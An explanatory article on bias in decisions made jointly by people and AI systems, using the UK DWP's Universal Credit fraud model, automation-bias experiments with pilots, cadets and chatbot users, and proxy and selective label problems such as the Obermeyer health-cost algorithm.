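# Biases in joint human and AI judgement within institutions

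## What counts as bias when people and AI systems decide together?

Courts, welfare offices, hospitals, employers and armed forces now make many of their decisions using both people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a program estimates how likely each patient is to deteriorate, and a nurse decides whom to see first. A program ranks job applicants, and a manager picks the ones to interview. A joint judgement is a decision to which at least one person and at least one AI system contribute, whoever formally signs it. Usually the AI system is a decision support system, which sorts, scores, summarises or recommends while a person keeps the formal authority to decide.

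Institutions often adopt AI systems hoping to get rid of human prejudice and carelessness. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies review concerned mainly with military teams, found that nobody had yet shown this to happen in complex real-world settings. It also called the way human and machine biases depend on each other a major concern. An error can start with the person, the records, the software or the way the office arranges its work, and then spread to the others. A claim for welfare benefits is a convenient example.

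### One claim in a benefits office

Suppose a woman who has just lost a cleaning job applies for help with her rent. A clerk records her income, address and household. A model compares this record with past claims and estimates, say, a 0.72 probability that her claim is fraudulent. The office's threshold for checking claims is 0.60, so hers is checked. A screen displays the number in red beside her name. A caseworker asks for payslips, looks them over, and pays or refuses. Later a supervisor reviews a sample of the week's decisions and can reverse them.

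Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run something close to this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a repayable sum to live on until regular payments begin. DWP provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It once required every applicant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid. DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a later process in which the benefit system sends claim data to a model in real time and the model returns a probability of fraud. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, scores above a threshold go to staff. An employee then reviews the available information and approves or declines the request. The claimant can appeal or ask again.

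Unlike the employee in the invented office, the DWP employee sees no score and does not know that the model sent the case. Staff also receive a random selection of requests that the model scored as low risk, mixed in with the rest.

### Error that leans one way

Bias is error that leans in one direction against a stated standard, while random error scatters around that standard. Suppose the true rent on four identical flats is £600. One clerk records £580, £615, £605 and £600. Another records £570, £575, £565 and £570, perhaps because an old form leaves out a service charge. The second clerk is more consistent but £30 too low on average, while the first clerk's average is correct. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US standards agency NIST, also distinguish random error, which may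 distort any one result but balances out on average, from bias, which does not balance out. Random error can still harm an individual, such as the tenant whose rent was recorded as £580, but processing more claims would not remove the bias caused by the old form.

The standard for judging bias needs stating because it is often not obvious. The *Report on Accounts* (2026) from the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, sets out how the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) separates fraud from claimant error. In both cases the claimant gave wrong information or failed to report a change, but the payment counts as fraud where there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent. A model that predicts "fraud" is therefore partly predicting what an official will suspect.

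### Inaccuracy and unfairness

Statisticians use "bias" to mean error that leans in one direction, while in law and politics it usually means unfair treatment of a group. Schwartz and colleagues note that US courts recognise two forms of this unfairness: treating someone less favourably because of a trait such as race or sex (disparate treatment), and applying a rule that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group (disparate impact).

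A process can be inaccurate or unfair without being both. If the office's software records every claimant's rent £30 too low, it is inaccurate in one direction but treats all groups alike. If the office pays everyone the right amount, but holds claims from people born abroad for three weeks of extra checks and pays all others the next day, it is plainly treating people born abroad unfairly. Both cases fit the definition above once someone states the standard, which is the true rent in the first case and equal waiting for equal claims in the second.

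Whether a system counts as biased can depend on the standard used. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared groups among the requests that the model scored between April 2024 and March 2025. The model was 2.27 times as likely to refer a non-UK national as a UK national, so it was heavily biased by a standard of equal referral. But the non-UK nationals it referred were refused about as often as the UK nationals it referred (a ratio of 0.97, a gap that chance could explain), so it was not biased by a standard of equally accurate referrals. Claimants aged 55 to 65 did badly by both standards. The model was 2.80 times as likely to refer them as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination" and committed to retraining the model.

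In these figures, a referral counts as correct if an employee refused to pay. If staff were too quick to refuse some group, the model's referrals of that group would look more accurate than they were.

The model referred couples somewhat less often than single claimants (a ratio of 0.83), and its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, meaning to end in a refusal (0.24). DWP counted this as a "good" outcome because its test was whether the two ratios fell on the same side of one, and both were below it. But the much lower refusal rate among referred couples suggests that the model was sending too many of them for checks.

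The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, applied another standard, which was whether the model uses nationality as a risk factor. The IMA reported in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that DWP had satisfied it, partly with classified material, that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor, and it took no further action. That finding is compatible with the ratio of 2.27, because a model that never receives a person's nationality can still refer non-UK nationals more often if it uses other features of a claim that are more common among them.

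DWP could test only age among the traits that equality law protects, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's optional equality questions. The journalist Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint to Parliament that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### Four kinds of bias and where they enter

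Data bias is a systematic gap between records and the facts that people take them to represent. It arises when someone makes the record or labels it afterwards. The National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that DWP classes some overpayments as the claimant's error even though its own records already showed the claimant's other benefits. The auditor would class these as official errors. DWP estimated that it overpaid £62 million in 2025–26 by failing to take income from other benefits into account. A model trained on such labels would learn to attribute some of the department's errors to claimants.

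Model bias is a systematic error in an AI system's output that comes from its training, objective or design. The surplus of mistaken referrals among people aged 55 to 65 is probably an example, but the ratios alone are not enough to tell whether the error came from the old records, from what the designers trained the model to predict, or from the staff refusals used as the benchmark.

Cognitive bias is a systematic error in how a person notices, weighs or recalls information. The caseworker who sees a score of 0.72 in red before opening the file may start from that number and find the payslips a little suspicious. The National Academies review describes this as anchoring on the system's recommendation and then gathering information to agree or disagree with it. Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. DWP hides the score and includes a random sample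 of cases to guard against such biases. Without the random sample, an employee could know that every case on the desk was high-risk without seeing a score.

System bias is a systematic error caused by how an organisation arranges a decision, through its rules, thresholds, workload, interfaces and links between databases. Suppose the software lets a caseworker refuse a flagged claim with one click but requires a written justification for paying it, and allows ten minutes per file. Refusals will rise even if the model is accurate and the staff are fair-minded. The choice of what to check for can also cause bias, since a check aimed only at fraud will correct overpayments but not underpayments. DWP estimates that claimants received £4.9 billion less than they were eligible for in 2025–26. Of that, £3.7 billion arose because claimants had not reported something that would have raised their payments,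 and DWP publishes that part separately from its fraud and error statistics.

Schwartz and colleagues, for example, divide bias differently, into three categories. Their human bias is close to cognitive bias, and their statistical and computational bias covers both data and model bias. Their systemic bias means institutional practices that favour some social groups over others, as in institutional racism. It is narrower than system bias in one respect, because it would exclude a badly designed form that serves everybody equally badly.

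In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed the older and better-known scheme, which sorts bias in computer systems by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises only once people use the system in a particular setting. In the benefits office, a long habit of distrusting claimants from one housing estate is a preexisting bias, which may reach the model through the data or the decision through the caseworker. If a screen has room for only twenty names and the twenty-first goes unread, the bias is technical. A model built for one benefit and later applied to another could develop an emergent bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum also use the word more strictly, calling a computer system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. By that test, the software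 that records everyone's rent £30 too low would be faulty but not biased. The four-way scheme counts it as biased, and has the practical advantage of showing which stage of the work needs repair.

### False positives, false negatives and base rates

A model that flags claims as fraudulent can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an honest claim that it flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. The number of each depends on the model and on the base rate, the share of all cases that actually have the property being looked for. The figures below are invented and assume 10,000 claims, a base rate of 5%, and a model that flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones.

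| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 400 | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Honest | 950 (false positives) | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Only 400 of the 1,350 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 30%. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

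With a base rate of 1% and the same model, the share of flagged claimants who are fraudsters drops to about 7%, because there are many more honest people for the model to flag wrongly. A caseworker who hears that the model "catches 80% of fraud" and concludes that a flagged claimant is 80% likely to be a fraudster has confused this share with the share of fraudsters the model flags.

Real base rates are hard to find. The National Audit Office gives fraud as 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, but that is a share of money, so it could reflect a few large frauds or many small ones. DWP reports that its advances model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, but most referrals could still be mistaken. If 5% of the random sample were fraudulent, 14.5% of the referrals would be. Trendall reports that staff refused around 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged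 over three years, or about 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Those refusals are the cases the model caught, and only the random sample of low-scored requests can give the department any idea of how many it missed.

In a separate programme, staff recheck existing Universal Credit claims. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that 21% of these reviews turn up a payment error, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. So roughly four in five of the people reviewed had correct claims.

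Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and no threshold eliminates both unless the model separates honest from fraudulent claims perfectly. Whether a given balance amounts to bias depends on what a flag is for. The hypothetical model flags 2.7 times as many claims as are fraudulent, which may be sensible if a flag means the file deserves a second look, but would greatly overstate fraud if a flag means the claimant is a fraudster.

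### People in, on and over the loop

Three phrases describe how people take part, though usage varies somewhat between fields. With a human *in* the loop, the system cannot complete the action until a person decides, as when a caseworker must sign each refusal. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, an office might pay low-risk claims automatically and let a supervisor halt the payments. A human *over* the loop sets the terms on which the system operates, such as its purpose, its threshold and whether the office uses it at all, without handling individual cases.

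One office can have all of these at once. DWP says there is "always a human intervention and decision" on the requests its model refers. A person is therefore involved in every refusal that follows a referral, while many approvals are automatic. By DWP's figures, the median wait was one day for requests that the model referred and staff then approved, and zero days for requests that no fraud control had picked out.

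None of the three phrases specifies how much the person affects the result. Formal authority is the right to decide, while influence is how far the outcome would change if the person's contribution changed. The caseworker in the invented office signs everything, but did not choose which claims arrived, what the screen showed or how many minutes each file would get. If that caseworker would have refused the same claims whatever the payslips showed, as long as the score was red, the caseworker has formal authority but almost no influence. Counting how often staff overrule the system is not enough to measure their influence, because a low count could mean that they defer to it or that its advice is usually good. A better test is to alter or hide the score on some files and see whether the decisions change. Schwartz and colleagues warn against assuming that human control will remedy bias. The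 National Academies review explains that adding a human reviewer can help less than expected because a person who considers the machine's advice before judging is no longer an independent check.

AI can also influence outcomes entirely before the formal decision. In October 2026, in answer to a parliamentary question about how many claims AI had sent for investigation, a minister said that DWP does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). According to IBTimes UK, the department has also confirmed that it is testing a model to help select Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making every decision on the selected cases. The two statements are compatible, since a review is not a fraud investigation. But caseworkers will not see the claims the model leaves out, and they have no say in which ones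 it leaves out.

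## When do people trust AI advice too much or too little?

A caseworker relies on software too much when they sign whatever it recommends, and too little when they ignore warnings that are nearly always right. Psychologists first measured over-reliance in aircraft cockpits, where computers monitored the instruments and issued instructions well before welfare offices had machine learning.

### A flight simulator in 1999

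Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who did a simulated flight task with a computer monitoring the aircraft for them and students who did it without one. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

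Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Missing an event because the system raised no alert is an error of omission. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Acting on wrong automated advice is an error of commission. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

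These students estimated on average that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Their doubts did not lead them to check the gauges, though all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. The aid still improved their scores overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the unaided students, because the help on 88 ordinary events outweighed the harm on the 12 where the aid failed. Keeping the aid on the basis of total score would be sensible unless one of those 12 events could bring down the aircraft.

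Professional pilots made similar errors. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely reported an engine fire. The pilots knew that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Almost all of them shut the engine down anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

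Skitka's explanation was partly that "people like to take short cuts". She also thought that people put in less effort when they share a task, even with a computer, and that they treat computers as authorities. The error rates can't distinguish between these explanations. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, may have looked without taking in what they showed, or may have read them and trusted the computer instead. Making the gauges easier to see would do little for someone who had read them and still trusted the computer.

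### Why a more accurate aid can produce more automation bias

Complacency means monitoring a system less carefully because it usually works. In a benefits office, it would mostly cause errors of omission. For example, a caseworker who has opened a hundred unflagged claims and found nothing wrong may not open the next one.

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reviewed the research in 2016 and found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call this a paradox in *What is Human in Judgment?*. The time it takes to check recommendations helps to explain it. If each check takes two minutes and the system is wrong one time in five, checking turns up a mistake every ten minutes on average. If the system is wrong one time in 100, checking turns up a mistake every three hours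 and twenty minutes, and most people will have stopped checking by then.

A more accurate system can leave fewer mistakes even when its user checks it less carefully. Suppose a weaker system gets 20 of every 100 cases wrong and its wary user catches 14, so six wrong decisions get through. A stronger system gets two wrong and its complacent user catches neither. The second user shows more automation bias, because they accept every wrong recommendation, but the office makes a third as many mistakes. The complacency does damage if the organisation was relying on the user to catch those two errors, or if they keep falling on the same group of people.

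It is also debatable whether always following a system that is right 98% of the time is a bias. If checking takes a lot of time or effort and the user alone would be right less often, deferring may be the best policy. In the 1999 experiment, deferring was clearly a mistake because the same screen showed gauges that were always right.

### Anchoring on a displayed score

Automation bias is easiest to see when the advice is a yes or a no. A score can also shift a judgement part of the way, through anchoring. Suppose that a caseworker would have put the chance of fraud at 0.30 from the payslips alone, but sees the model's score of 0.72 first and settles on 0.50. The weight *w* that the caseworker gives to the score comes from

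final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × score,

which here makes *w* about 0.48. Some weight is sensible if the score carries information, and anchoring is the excess. A caseworker who sees 0.72 first never forms the estimate of 0.30, so the excess shows up only when other staff judge the same files with the score hidden.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's first impressions of an AI system last. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each figure came with the words "according to the AI", though the researchers had written the suggestions. The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven.

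The kind of mistake mattered much more. The workers caught 82% of the figures with a spelling or digit error and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules in the tutorial. Because everyone saw a suggested figure, we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided. But a wrong suggestion that looks reasonable is evidently much harder to catch than a typing error.

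### Algorithm aversion and selective adherence

People also reject advice they would do better to follow. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make an error, even when it outperforms humans overall. If the algorithm errs in 10 cases out of 100 and the person in 20, abandoning the algorithm after one error adds 10 errors per 100 cases.

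Aversion can be as dangerous as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

A person can also trust advice too much in some cases and too little in others. Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined it together with automation bias in a 2022 paper on decisions in the public sector. For example, a caseworker might accept 90% of fraud flags on claimants from a housing estate with a bad reputation, but only 50% of equally well-founded flags on everybody else. If both groups receive the same number of flags, the caseworker accepts 70%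 overall, which could look like healthy independent judgement. An experimenter can detect the bias by attaching the same recommendation to files that are identical except for the address.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future army officers are especially prone to automation bias. In May 2025 they ran an experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had some university education. This comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had used to study automation bias in the general population in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

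Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft under a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier rounds, the features were partly obscured but participants could still work out the right answer. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden.

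Participants gave an answer in each round. In about one round in nine, that answer was final. In the others, they then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The study randomised the adviser, the description and whether the recommendation was correct.

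To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues used the easier rounds with AI advice. Their main results were as follows.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was right ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

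The cadets made errors of commission in 3.9% of rounds, less than half the public's rate of 9.0%. Both figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds include those in which the advice was right. These totals are close to the roughly 524 cadet rounds and 1,560 public rounds that should have had AI advice, right or wrong, given that four of the nine conditions involved AI and each person had five easier rounds. The last row of the table comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice, so it is the better guide to how people respond when the AI is mistaken.

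The figures for aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues say their filter picked out advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Because right and wrong advice were equally likely, only about half of the rounds could have met that condition, but the totals are twice that. So "did not switch when the advice was right" must include rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would count as averse to algorithms every time the AI agreed.

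The AI's advice should have been right in about 258 of the 516 cadet rounds, and the cadets kept their answer in 229 of those. For all 229 to be real rejections of the advice, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong almost 90% of the time. That is unlikely, because there were only two possible answers and the cadets had got 77% right during practice. The near-identical 44.4% and 45.1% are both close to 50% mainly because the advice was right half the time and people seldom changed their answers. They do not show that the cadets and the public were equally reluctant to take good advice, or that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

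The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, and it remains after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of it. Its cause is much less clear. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so it was quite reasonable for them to switch to the answer of an "extensively tested" AI, though its advice was actually no better than chance. The public sample also answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge of AI had changed little over that time, and that the task did not depend on such knowledge. But the cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of their military training from that of selection, nationality or three more years of AI in the news. Kahn and colleagues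 acknowledge that they cannot prove the training was responsible.

The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because a round without a recommendation ended at the first answer. And the cadets had to answer before seeing the advice, which protects against anchoring. In many workplaces, people see the score before they have formed a view, so they may well rely on it more than the cadets did.

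### Language model assistants

Chatbots answer questions about almost anything in fluent prose and give reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people use a chatbot when it is wrong. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, online and in a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, using seven reasoning puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

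Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, the 121 people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. The 238 with the assistant got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong.

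People opened the chat in only about half of the trials. Across all three experiments, when they opened it and received a wrong answer, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender", and they apply the term to every trial in which people followed the wrong answer.

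That count overstates the assistant's influence, for a reason similar to the problem with the West Point aversion figures. The planted error was the answer that people tend to reach on their own, and more than half of the unaided answers were wrong, so some participants who "followed" the assistant would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of its influence. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all trials in the first experiment, and people had opened the chat in 52.8% of them. If the assistant affected only those who opened it, it changed the answer from right to wrong in a net total of about 27 in every 100 consultations. This effect is large, but much smaller than 73% suggests. A matching answer also doesn't show whether someone accepted the advice without thinking or checked it badly.

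Because right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt, people with an assistant that was wrong half the time still averaged about 51%, slightly better than people working alone. Their confidence rose much more, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and did not fall reliably among those who received more wrong answers. Nave told Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". People who become more confident whether or not the assistant is right will struggle to use one that way. AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and when people had an incentive to be accurate.

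### What moves reliance up or down

Time pressure can make people worse at correcting an AI's errors without making them more likely to follow its wrong answers. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants opened the chat about as often as those without a limit (49.9% of trials against 53.9%) and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). But in the combined data, when people received a wrong answer, those under time pressure rejected it and found the correct one in only 6.2% of trials, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder aircraft rounds. Those rounds varied both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the increase cannot be attributed to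 time pressure alone.

Expertise in the task gives some protection. In the survey of 9,000 adults, each practice round that a person got right lowered the rate of switching to follow AI advice by about one percentage point. The effect of AI knowledge is less simple. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index, and estimated that people switched after AI advice 20% of the time at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, overconfidence among those who know a little, and better judgement among those who know a lot.

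The curve is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Switching includes changes to the right answer as well as to the wrong one, so more switching does not necessarily mean more bias. Three-quarters of the respondents also scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, so few people scored high enough to establish the drop at the top. Professional experience does not always protect people from being misled, as the pilots with the false fire alarm showed, and wrong AI suggestions have misled experienced radiologists too.

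How much people rely on AI advice depends on their attitudes as well as their knowledge. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Beck and colleagues found that people who liked AI missed more of its errors. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall.

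In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when it was "still undergoing testing" (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to them. Matched members of the public hardly reacted to the description (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But the adviser described as extensively tested was wrong as often as the other, so the cadets were in effect trusting a label. An office that buys software because of a vendor's accuracy claim is in much the same position until it checks the claim on its own cases.

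Rewards sometimes help people judge AI advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers, without feedback on each answer, and found no consistent effect. This suggests that feedback accounted for much of the improvement, although Shaw and Nave did not test it separately from the money. Administrators rarely get such feedback. For example, a caseworker who wrongly refuses an honest claim may find out only if the claimant appeals.

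People seem to check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable, but formally holding them accountable seems to help less. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights with automation failures and made some of them formally accountable for their performance, which did not significantly change how well they performed. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for that link only after the experiment, and it may exist because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to remember confirming instrument readings that had never been there. Staff who are asked afterwards whether they checked the evidence could therefore sincerely give a wrong answer.

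## What biases come from the data and the model?

A caseworker who trusts software exactly as much as its accuracy warrants will still make biased decisions if the software's errors tend in one direction. This bias can come from the records developers use to train a model or from how they train it. Language models, which write text instead of producing scores, can also make errors unrelated to the institution's records.

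### Stale, patchy and second-hand records

A record is stale if the facts have changed since someone made it. In the invented benefits office, the woman who has just lost a cleaning job may still appear in payroll data as employed, so the model's inputs include a wage she no longer earns. Stale records cause bias when the facts mostly change in one direction. If rents rise by 5% a year and the office's figures are two years old, a flat listed at £600 now costs about £660, and almost every rent on record is too low.

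Outdated records also affect some people more than others. Suppose the office updates its employment records once a year. Just before the update, a claimant who changes jobs every four years has about a one in four chance of having a wrong record, while a casual worker who changes jobs every three months almost certainly has one. If the model treats a mismatch between the record and the claim as a sign of fraud, it will flag honest casual workers far more often than other honest claimants. A military target list can become outdated in the same way when a building changes use.

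Records also cover some places better than others. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will happen so that police can patrol there. The method comes from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for that area for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The primer quotes an explanation that this works better for earthquakes because "you have seismographs everywhere". Police officers are not everywhere, so records of offences that victims seldom report, such as drug possession, mostly show where officers looked.

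Using victims' reports instead of arrests does not solve the problem if some communities report crime less often. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who generated artificial crimes and deleted some to match how often people in each district report crime. They ran two forecasting models on the remaining crimes, and both predicted fewer hot spots in the districts that report less, whatever the true crime rate.

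Records also depend on how people classify events. An officer may record a shove as an assault or not record it at all, and that decision enters the model's data as fact. Such decisions do not always affect the model much. Semsar and colleagues describe a test in which Brantingham added or removed between 2% and 20% of the crimes in a dataset, to imitate officers who exaggerate or play down offences. Adding 10% noticeably shifted the forecasting model's parameters, but more than 10% had to be removed to have a similar effect.

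AI systems increasingly suggest labels for people to check. In the greenhouse gas experiment, Beck and colleagues required some workers to supply the right figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong. This extra effort made them accept more wrong suggestions. A model trained on labels like these will learn the mistakes of the model that suggested them. Checking whether two annotators agree may not reveal these mistakes, because both may have accepted the same wrong suggestion.

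### Proxy labels

Developers often cannot get data on the thing they care about, so they train a model to predict something easier to measure, called a proxy label. Even if the records are accurate and the model predicts the proxy well, the decisions will be biased if the gap between the proxy and the real goal is wider for some groups than for others.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. It did not use race as an input. The researchers compared its scores with the insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients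 at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm was close to unbiased in predicting cost but heavily biased as a measure of illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Both results can be true because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work and child care commitments, lower trust in doctors and doctors' own attitudes.

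Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. These measures of severity matter because the number of conditions is itself a proxy for need, and a patient with two severe illnesses may need more help than one with four mild ones.

To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model probably would not reach this widely quoted figure, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict.

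In a second experiment, which better shows what changing the label can achieve, the researchers trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions was somewhat worse at predicting cost, which is a drawback only if the programme's purpose is to find expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

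Doctors corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled people at random among those with the same scores. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

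### Selective labels

Sometimes an institution has the right label, but only for the cases it chose to examine or accept. Labels like this are called selective labels. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how well a candidate works only after hiring them (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). Doctors have the same problem when they give a definitive test only to patients they suspect of being ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on this "verification bias". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from child welfare, auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

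The damage depends partly on how the developer treats the missing outcomes. Suppose two housing estates each produce 1,000 benefit claims, of which 5% are fraudulent. Investigators open 400 files at random from the first estate and find 20 frauds, then open 100 at random from the second and find 5. If the developer counts every unopened file as honest, the estates appear to have fraud rates of 2% and 0.5%, only because investigators opened four times as many files from the first.

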